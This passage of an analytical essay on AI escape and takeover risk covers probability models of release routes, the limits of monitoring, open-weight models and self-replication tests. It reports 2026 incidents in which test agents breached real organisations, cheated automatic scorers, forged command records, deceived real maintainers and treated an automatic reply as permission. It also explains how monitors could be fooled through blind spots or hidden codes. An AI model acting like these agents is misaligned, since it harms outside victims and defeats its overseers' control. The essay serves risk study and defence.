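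- It could bring an economic or military advantage. A company whose AI runs the business may outcompete one whose AI has to wait for human approval, and new firms with little to lose might take the risk first. Sotala mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 through a software fault, as a sign that firms will trust machines with a great deal of money. He also describes armed forces that want people to supervise robotic weapons without having to approve each shot.
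- The builders might object to the confinement on ethical grounds, or come to think of the AI as something like their child.
- They might believe that it is safe, either because it seems too limited to be a threat or because they think they have given it good values. Sotala noted that many AI systems in 2016 already had a direct internet connection for the first of these reasons.
- They might be desperate. Someone who is dying or losing a war could prefer a small chance that the AI will save them to no chance at all.

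In his later summary Sotala added criminals and terrorists, who might release an AI in order to cause harm.

Finally, the AI might be in control in practice without leaving its box. If its advice has been good for years, people may stop checking it, and an employee who follows the advice is safer from blame than one who overrules it. Sotala gives the example of robots that find snipers and point them out to soldiers. He argues that once the soldiers trust the robot completely, giving it a gun would only remove a formality.

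Much of this has held up. Companies now connect capable systems to the internet for commercial reasons, which was the first reason Sotala gave for release. The third route is harder to judge, because following a machine's advice is often sensible and it isn't obvious when the machine has taken control. This route also depends on people carrying out the AI's plans, and some plans would require them to ignore very obvious signs of danger.

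If Sotala is right, the required step was the ability to act freely, and escape was one way of completing it. This reduces the effect of removing the escape. Suppose that someone in 2016 gave escape a probability of 0.05, voluntary release 0.3 and control from inside the box 0.1, and treated them as independent. The chance of at least one was then

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.40.$$

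If release is now certain, its probability becomes 1 and the risk goes up by a factor of 2.5. Someone who had considered only escape would have multiplied the risk by 20. These numbers are again illustrative, and the true factor would be even lower if the routes favour capable systems.

Release probably favours systems capable of causing a catastrophe. People want to use systems that are good at useful work, and Carlsmith expects the pressure to deploy a system to be strong when it could design a vaccine or win a war. People also prefer systems that seem well behaved, which keeps out openly hostile ones but would not keep out a system that behaves well only to get deployed, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

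### Adding up several routes

Sotala says that his routes are not mutually exclusive, and the way one combines them makes a large difference. If three routes to catastrophe each have a probability of 0.1 and are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^3 \approx 0.27.$$

Just adding the three numbers would give 0.3, which is right only if no two of them can happen together.

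Independence is a strong assumption for AI, because the routes tend to need the same thing. Whether a misaligned AI escapes, gets released or gives bad advice from inside its box, it has to be misaligned in the first place and capable enough to do great harm. Suppose that this shared condition has a probability of 0.2 and that, if it holds, each route succeeds half the time. Each route taken alone still has a probability of $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, but the total is

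$$0.2 \times \left(1 - (1 - 0.5)^3\right) = 0.175.$$

The difference grows with the length of the list. Ten independent routes at 0.1 each would give a total of 0.65. With the shared condition, ten routes give just under 0.2, and adding more can't raise the total above 0.2. A long list of ways in which an AI could gain power is therefore weak evidence of a high risk unless there is also reason to think the shared condition is likely. With a long list, though, blocking one route won't help much. Even in the example with three routes, blocking one only reduces the risk from 0.175 to 0.15, whereas halving the probability of the shared condition would halve the risk.

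Internet access, published weights and broad internal permissions can be counted as new routes to catastrophe, but their misalignment risks are linked because a single model can have all three. If that model is harmless, none of the three routes leads to catastrophe through misalignment. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and a sufficiently capable model, whether or not the model is misaligned. Misuse and misalignment risks are therefore closer to independent than the risks from two misalignment routes, though both kinds of risk depend on how capable models become.

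### Many copies and many attempts

Early scenarios usually had one system in one box, while a company today may run thousands of copies of a model at once. A small chance of disaster in each run can then become a large one overall. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the chance is about 10% over 100 attempts, 63% over 1,000, and more than 99% over 5,000.

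Copies of one model are far from independent because they all have the same weights. If the model can't write a working attack program, or has no tendency to seek power, running it a thousand times won't change that. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that a model with the flaw causes a disaster in one run out of ten. The average chance per run is one in a thousand, but the chance that 1,000 runs produce at least one disaster is only about 1%, because in the other 99% of cases there is no flaw to cause one, however many times the model runs.

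The shared weights can also increase the risk. In that 1% of cases, about a hundred of the 1,000 runs go wrong, perhaps at the same time. If a catastrophe requires fifty copies to work together, the shared flaw could produce it, while 1,000 independent runs, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, almost never would. Copies are still only partly correlated, because they get different instructions and tools, and people who download a published model can change its weights. Models from different companies are less alike, but the companies use similar training methods and may well end up with similar flaws.

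The formula also assumes that nobody learns from earlier attempts. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. The laboratory would probably then look for the same behaviour in its other systems, making later attempts less likely to succeed. He also warns that more strategic systems are better at predicting which attempts people will catch. The failures that developers see may therefore come mostly from weaker systems, and a period without failures could mean that systems have become either safer or more careful.

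### How long chains and long lists mislead

All these calculations use guessed numbers, and critics have argued that multiplying long chains of guesses produces answers that are too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three main objections and then replies to them.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that people don't use conditional probabilities, even when they mean to. If three surprising things have happened, their picture of the world was probably wrong, and a fourth surprise should seem more likely than it did at the start. He thinks the forecaster Nate Silver made this mistake when he divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. People also forget that there may be another way to reach a stage, which would make some of the listed steps unnecessary. And they avoid extreme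 probabilities, so adding stages lowers the total whatever the subject. If six steps should each be given 95%, their joint probability is 74%, but a cautious person who gives each 80% gets 26%.

Yudkowsky had used one of Kaufman's posts as an example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors could revive someone whose body or brain had been frozen after death. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities, saw no serious alternative route to revival, and had wanted the answer to be high. He accepted that it is very hard to imagine properly that the earlier stages have happened, but he still thought the method was better than guessing the total. He noted that businesses use it to predict how many potential customers will get through each stage and buy something. This only modestly supports using it on AI, because a business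 can check its guess for each stage against thousands of real customers.

Carlsmith knew of the objection and tried to guard against it. He rewrote his six-premise argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That isn't much of a check, because he deliberately made the numbers in the different versions consistent. He also argued that short arguments can mislead, since one premise can hide several conditions that must all be true. He agreed that his figure was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises, but he would have added only a percentage point or two for that. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said he didn't think the main exceptions he could see made up more than about half of the risk.

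In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. But he used the same chain as Carlsmith and got a result about 15 times higher, so most of their disagreement must be about AI and not about the method. Carlsmith expected this to be true of most people who disagreed with him.

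*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects instead that Carlsmith's chain makes safety look like the normal outcome. The reviewer would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Framed that way, safety may be the outcome that requires many things to go right. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft pointed out that if five things must all happen for a catastrophe, any one of them failing prevents it. The same facts can therefore be a chain of requirements for one outcome and a list of alternative routes to the other, so the form of the argument can't settle which outcome is more likely.

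Lists of alternatives have the opposite bias. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone who slightly overestimates each item on a long list will greatly overestimate the total. Suppose the right estimate for each of six independent routes is 2%, which makes the chance of at least one occurring about 11%. Someone who finds 2% uncomfortably precise and writes 10% for each gets 47%. The post adds that people rarely do this calculation. They call the case disjunctive and leave the listener with an impression of high risk, which is harder to check than a number.

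Each item on such a list can also depend on several other conditions. In a LessWrong discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, one reader, who admitted to having read the posts only briefly, objected that Sotala had left out many things that would have to happen. The objection has some force, because a voluntary release leads to catastrophe only if the AI is also misaligned, capable enough, and able to act before anyone stops it.

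Both biases affect what happens when someone removes the escape step from an estimate. If they gave escape a probability of 0.5 simply because they had no idea how likely it was, removing it doubles their estimate because of their uncertainty, not because they have learned anything about AI. If they then add internet access, published weights and internal permissions as three new routes at a seemingly cautious 10% each, the estimate rises again for much the same reason. It is safer to start with the systems' capabilities and estimate, for each level, how likely a catastrophe would be with and without the box.

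## When developers give a model internet access

A model with internet access can act on the outside world, but its developer still holds the weights and can stop the service. Whether the model could then cause a catastrophe depends on how much it would have to do first and whether anyone would notice in time. Several 2026 incidents, in which models under test attacked real organisations, provide some evidence on both points.

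### What the connection supplies and what the developer keeps

An agent with internet access can open accounts, download tools, use other people's computers and write to strangers. It can also collect passwords and access keys that their owners accidentally exposed. OpenAI's technical report on the July attack describes an agent that found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Another agent took over a customer's program on a cloud service and worked from there.

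The obstacles that websites put in the way of automated sign-ups can slow a persistent model without stopping it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a Claude model that needed an email address to open an account on a site for sharing software. To get an address it needed a phone number, and it tried several ways to find the money for one and failed. Eventually it found a free email provider that let it sign up.

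Every step the agent takes still goes through the developer's servers, so the developer can record and filter what the model does. OpenAI describes three layers of protection against people misusing its released models for hacking: training the model to refuse some requests, classifiers (separate programs that look for dangerous activity), and a later search for abuse that got past both. Its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also lists monitoring of complete records of what agents do, including the reasoning they write before acting.

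The developer can also stop the model, though this may take longer than expected. OpenAI began containing the July attack on the 20th. By the 23rd, its staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research models involved and locked away the weights. They then found another version from the same family, which their search had missed, and shut it down on the 29th. OpenAI does not suggest that the model had hidden this version.

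Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done outside. A program an agent left on someone else's computer can keep running, and a stolen password works until its owner changes it. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

### The argument from the number of actions

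Shlegeris argues that the manipulative companion chatbot would need to take so many actions that its developer would have many chances to notice, and this applies to monitored models in general. In the same essay for Redwood Research, he explains that people find it very hard to gain enough wealth, weaponry or influence to matter globally. An AI would therefore have to take either a few actions far beyond human ability or a very large number of ordinary ones. He expects the first models able to transform society to need many ordinary actions.

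Suppose that a monitor has a chance $q$ of catching and stopping each suspicious action, and that these chances are independent. The probability that a plan of $n$ actions goes through is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

A monitor that stops only 1% of suspicious actions would let a plan of 100 actions through 37% of the time, but a plan of 500 actions less than 1% of the time. If Shlegeris is right about the number of actions, even a poor monitor could stop the plan.

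The chances may not be independent, however. If there is a probability $b$ that the monitor can't recognise this kind of action at all, the plan goes through with probability

$$b + (1-b)(1-q)^n,$$

which never falls below $b$, however long the plan is. Shlegeris gives examples of such blind spots. A model might find a message that convinces the monitoring program that everything is fine, or it might do its planning in a code hidden in ordinary text.

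An alarm is also useless unless somebody acts on it. If a monitor flags 10% of suspicious actions and staff stop the agent after only 1% of those flags, then $q$ is 0.001, and a plan of 500 actions has a 61% chance of going through. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

The argument is strongest for a model that can reach the internet but not its own weights. Shlegeris thinks starting an unmonitored copy would take far fewer steps than causing a catastrophe, but an agent can start a copy only if it can run the weights.

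### The July attack on Hugging Face

To run ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and one another. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the products' standing instructions or automatic review of risky actions. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers.

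Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents met on an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential material from their report, but they said it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

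The agents had to get past OpenAI's network controls before they could attack anyone. They reached the internet on 8 July. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of the workers (processing units) behind Hugging Face's dataset service, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers. Wijk and colleagues think most already had a way to produce the right answers and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make the cheating look legitimate.

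Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm came on the 19th, for different activity inside its systems, and it made the connection the next day. There had been earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. The staff on duty traced it to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
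- On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and closed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on the 7th.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response. This complicates the argument that agents are easier to stop when they have to take many actions. The agents gave OpenAI many chances to catch them, and its tools raised alarms before any agent had broken into Hugging Face, but the attack still happened.

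### Anthropic's tests with the internet left on

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The model's task in these tests was to break into a computer in a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and misuse monitoring, although the models still had their safety training.

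In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but did not stop for that reason. Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

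The earliest of these incidents took place in April, and nobody noticed until the search in July, which found all three within two days. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed either. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests the day the first suspicious records turned up.

In these cases, the Claude models did not try to break out of anything, and they got into the victims' systems with basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. It is unknown whether they could have escaped a properly sealed sandbox, but they didn't need that skill to harm outsiders. A working barrier might well have prevented all three break-ins. The cases are therefore evidence that less skilful attackers can do some harm when they have access without having to escape. Because the damage was very far from a catastrophe, they are little help in estimating how much harm such attackers could do.

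### The Institute's tests with the internet switched on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents needed to download tools and that a human attacker would also have a connection. The Institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, with the developers' hacking classifiers turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

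Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the comparison is less informative than it seems. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. SC Media reports that an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, and that the agent tried to discredit him from another fake account. The maintainer refused the code. The Institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person and could easily have been worse.

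The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The Institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm. Nobody had been using a purpose-built tool to watch the agents live.

Poor instructions may explain part of the behaviour. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several they were not, but did not cover how they could use the open internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task without going outside the permitted systems. The Institute does not think this is the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

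### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

The Institute later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of the outside world, looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the sandbox had no internet connection, the classifiers were again off, and the testers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts.

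Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after the Institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Unlike the two older models, it often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic.

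The test could not harm outsiders, and the Institute found the behaviour because it was looking for it. The main doubt about the result is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated. OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, found Astra significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take harmful unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. The two results are compatible if Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary work but worse in a hacking exercise without safeguards. In that case, the 29.2% is a poor estimate of how often customers would see the behaviour, but it is still useful to anyone who runs such exercises.

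Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test of ability, published by the Institute in December 2026, in which models were supposed to attack a well-protected simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had automatic protection software but no security team, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the Institute had intended. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. That would give a real security team many hours to react, but the test can't show whether one would have.

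The table applies the four conditions of a full escape to the three real incidents and the simulation.

| Case | Outside reach | Custody of the weights | Freedom from oversight | Durability against shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Yes, after they crossed a boundary | No known loss | Partly: product safeguards were off, but OpenAI kept records | No: OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood |
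| Anthropic's three incidents | Yes, by mistake | No known loss | Partly: safeguards were off and nobody noticed at the time | No: Anthropic could end the tests at will |
| The Institute's 122 runs | Yes, on purpose | No known loss | Partly: classifiers were off, but general monitoring worked | No: the Institute ended the runs within an hour |
| The Astra simulation | Only simulated | No known loss | Partly: classifiers were off | Not part of the test |

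The agents in the July attack came closest to weakening oversight for themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 7% of the agents whose records they examined had made the record show one command while a different one ran. The forgeries they found were small trials, but more careful ones would have been harder to find.

### High volumes of use

In each of the real incidents, the testers had records of what the agents were doing, but nobody read them in time. The resulting delay was about three days at the Institute, twelve days at OpenAI and three months at Anthropic.

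The amount of material is one reason for such delays. Anthropic was looking for six runs among 141,006. A screening program that wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand would have added about 141 false alarms, which a few people could check. At the same rate, a service with ten million runs a day would produce 10,000 false alarms daily, and staff might start to ignore the warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms.

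Developers can use AI to read the records, but then they have to trust the AI. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. Copies of it had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the copy doing the analysis had misled them.

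High volume is less of a problem for a monitor that can act by itself. Since the incidents, Anthropic has added a classifier to its internal cyber tests that blocks attempts to get out of the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Some false alarms are acceptable in a test, where they only interrupt a run, but customers would tolerate fewer of them.

### Privacy guarantees

Shlegeris admits that his argument fails if the developer can't use its many chances, and gives strict privacy guarantees as an example. If a company promises not to look at a customer's conversations, nobody sees the failed attacks that would normally serve as warnings, so an attacker can keep trying different ways around the safeguards until one works.

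Automatic filters can still block individual requests without keeping them. They would struggle to catch a plan split into requests that each look harmless, because detecting it requires comparing the requests. Shlegeris suggests that governments might have to forbid such strict privacy guarantees for models capable of causing a catastrophe, or that developers might have to verify who their customers are. Either measure has a drawback, since hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want privacy. The 2026 incidents provide no evidence about this problem, because the organisations running the models were free to read everything.

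### Many agents acting together

A group of agents can divide a plan so that each does only a small part of it. In the July attack, one agent found working credentials and posted them for others to use. After one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's systems reveal private data and another repeated it, hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A monitor that reads each agent's record separately would see only part of this and could easily misjudge how far the group had got.

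Copies of the same model also tend to go along with each other. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, and more than 90% quickly joined the attack. In a human conspiracy of that size, somebody would probably warn the authorities. A developer can't count on each copy of a model as an independent chance of a warning.

On the other hand, a large group produces more activity that a developer could notice. The agents in July wrote to each other constantly. In the weeks before the attack, agents had overloaded an internal service until it failed, which led to the alarm of 5 July. Working together increases the number of actions and spreads them over more records, which makes detection easier for a developer that analyses the traffic between agents and harder for one that doesn't.

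### A few actions with large effects

A developer would have few chances to stop an AI that could cause a catastrophe with a handful of actions. Shlegeris knew of no compelling argument that an AI could do this. The best he had heard was that a model might corrupt the data used to train its successors, which would require access to the developer's internal systems, not just the internet.

Supply-chain attacks are a weaker example, but they do work over the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded one package, which then ran on 15 systems without any further action by the model. It also got into a company the model had never heard of. But the upload came after a long and visible search for an email address, a phone number and money. In the Institute's simulation, Astra had to write malicious code, invent people and get a reviewer to trust them before the attack could succeed. A monitor has plenty to notice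 in the early steps of such an attack, but the later steps happen on other people's machines, where the model's developer can't see them, so the developer would have to catch the attack before the code is published. After that, the victims depend on other defences, such as the software site's own security system, which removed Mythos 5's package.

### A warning of takeover or a containable security failure

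Some AI safety researchers see the July attack as a warning of takeover. Hundreds of agents pursued a shared goal that nobody had given them, organised the work for days and tried to falsify their records. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. More capable agents might put the same effort into hiding inside the company that runs them. If the company then relied on them to build and supervise later models, they could gradually take control of it and of the systems it supplies to governments. The Institute's results make this more plausible in one respect, because its agents deceived real people without being told to.

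Others see a security failure that developers can fix. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary tests afterwards, it found that its normal product software and instructions could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer, and that its automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

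Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents, and on 30 July described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it said they also reflected two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also trained a model on 80 tasks that the model could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tried to evade its monitoring. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly. If cheating in training is a main cause, developers have something specific to fix, though Anthropic had already been trying to remove such tasks before its own models attacked real companies.

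Other incidents lack detailed reports. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further cases of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones.

So far the evidence fits a security failure better. People stopped the agents once they understood what was happening, there is no known loss of model weights, and the safeguards that might have prevented much of the harm already existed. But testers switch those safeguards off to learn what a new model can do, which weakens this view, because the models they know least about tend to run with little protection. The takeover view assumes that agents would deceive people as persistently as they tried to deceive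 a scoring program, and would then survive an attempt to shut them down. OpenAI found little sign that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers. The terms OpenAI had agreed with Wijk and colleagues did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the investigation does not settle the main disagreement between the two views.

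## When the weights are published

In the 2026 test incidents, people ended the attacks by stopping agents on machines that they or the developer controlled. Nobody can stop every copy of a model whose weights anyone can download. A published model is therefore harder to shut down than an escaped one, although it may be harmless and most people who download it want it for ordinary work.

### What publication does that an escape would not

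A model that had copied itself out of a data centre would have a few copies on rented or hijacked machines and would have to hide them from people looking for them. A published model doesn't have to hide, because many people hold copies legally and hosting companies compete to run them. It also doesn't need the skill to break out, so publication releases weaker systems that containment would have stopped.

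According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it is cheap to remove the refusals that a developer has trained into a published model. If someone finds another way past the safeguards, the developer can't fix the copies on other people's machines.

Attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards to misuse it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Decoder describes a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking or the writing of exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws.

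Shlegeris's argument from the number of actions fails here, because the developer receives no record of what people do with a downloaded model. Others may still notice a plan. A cloud company can see odd activity on its machines, a bank can question a payment, and a victim's security staff can find the intrusion. But each sees only part of the plan and can't compare it with what the model's other users are doing.

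Finally, a developer can wait to publish its weights but can't take them back afterwards, and a shutdown order to the developer won't affect copies held by others. AISI describes the risk of misuse from dangerous open-weight models as "persistent and irreversible". Being unable to recall the weights matters most when the tests before release miss something, which can happen even to careful testers because people keep building better harnesses after release.

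Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a computer worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, using a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They note that earlier work had dismissed models of that size as too weak to pose a serious hacking or self-replication threat. The model was published in 2025, and they left its weights unchanged. With a harness that supplied the technical information it lacked, it could spread through a test network. A developer that had judged the model harmless at release might have been right about every harness available at the time.

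The same result gives reason to doubt one of the few protections that could survive publication, which is leaving harmful material out of the training data. AISI reports early evidence that this can stop a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones. How well it works in practice is unclear, and a harness that lets the model look things up may restore some of what the developer left out.

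### Three pathways from a published model

A person might direct the model to do harm, for instance by asking it for malicious software, testing the code and asking for corrections. The person makes the decisions, so the attack ends if they give up.

A person might also set the model running as an agent and leave it alone. The instructions could be harmful, as with a worm, or careless, such as telling an agent with a bank account and no limits to make as much money as it can. The agent then has to handle unexpected problems on its own, and it may keep running after its owner has lost interest or control.

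In the third pathway, an agent doing ordinary work on somebody's server copies itself elsewhere without anyone asking it to, perhaps because it could not finish its task if someone switched it off. The copies then keep themselves running and spread. This pathway is the closest of the three to Bostrom's sequence, and the only one that requires the model to have its own aim of copying itself.

Nobody has to steal or smuggle out the weights in any of these cases, but other steps remain.

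| Still needed | A person directs the model | A person sets it running | The model keeps itself running and spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aim that leads to harm | The person's | The person's, or a careless instruction | The model's own |
| Hardware | The person buys, rents or steals it | The person supplies the first machine; the model has to find more if it is to outlast him | The model has to rent or hijack all of it beyond its first machine |
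| Money | The person pays | The person pays at first; later the model has to earn, steal or do without | The model has to earn, steal or do without |
| Skill | Person and model share the work | Mostly the model's, helped by a harness that the person chose | The model's, including the upkeep of its own installation |
| Access to targets | Either can look for them | The model has to find them | The model has to find them |

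Larger models need hardware that is harder to get. The worm's model fits on one A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each, so just holding them would take 18 such processors. A criminal with money can rent that many, but a model that spread by hijacking machines would have few it could fit on. Small models are improving too. In August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched the best models of a year or less before, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI.

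A person directing the model pays little to run it. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated company network, using 100 million tokens, would cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Skill is also becoming less of an obstacle, at least for some attacks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had produced exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and the exploits required only one click from the victim. Professional researchers were running the model, so a beginner might do much worse.

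Access to targets varies with the kind of harm. Anyone can try to break into a badly maintained computer on the internet, but a biological attack requires materials, a laboratory and someone to do the physical work. Downloading the weights provides none of these. A model acting alone would have to persuade or pay people to provide them, and many of its plans would probably fail at that step.

### Tests of self-replication

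The UK AI Security Institute tests the skills a model would need to spread by itself with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model on it, and keeping access to it. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. On the 11 evaluations that the institute used to compare models over time, the best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts. By summer 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60%.

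These figures are averages over separate, simplified tasks in a controlled setting. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping those copies in place. To replicate in the real world, a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing, and AISI thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage this.

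Suppose, for illustration, that a model had a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages. It would complete all four with probability $0.6^4$, or about 13%. If it could download its weights, three stages would remain, and the probability would rise to $0.6^3$, or about 22%. But keeping copies running still matters more than obtaining the weights.

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested hacking and copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of an open-weight model on it. Each server had one flaw that was easy to exploit, no defences, and the hardware to run the copy. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

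Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that runs on one A100 GPU, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse, or 33%. Another small model took full control of the server in about a third of its runs but never got a copy working. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, or 19%, and refused in another 77. Those refusals would deter an attacker unwilling to make much effort, but anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

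The researchers also gave the task to closed models, which had to install Qwen's weights because they could not reach their own. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Published weights may therefore be useful to a model that cannot get its own weights out of a data centre. It could set up an open model elsewhere and pass on its notes and instructions, though it couldn't be sure that a different model would carry them out faithfully. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent noticed that the weights were public and, without any suggestion to do so, downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine.

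In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. It did this in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with a single prompt and no further help. However, Air and colleagues had set up each machine so that the next victim was always at the same address, which meant the agents never had to look for one.

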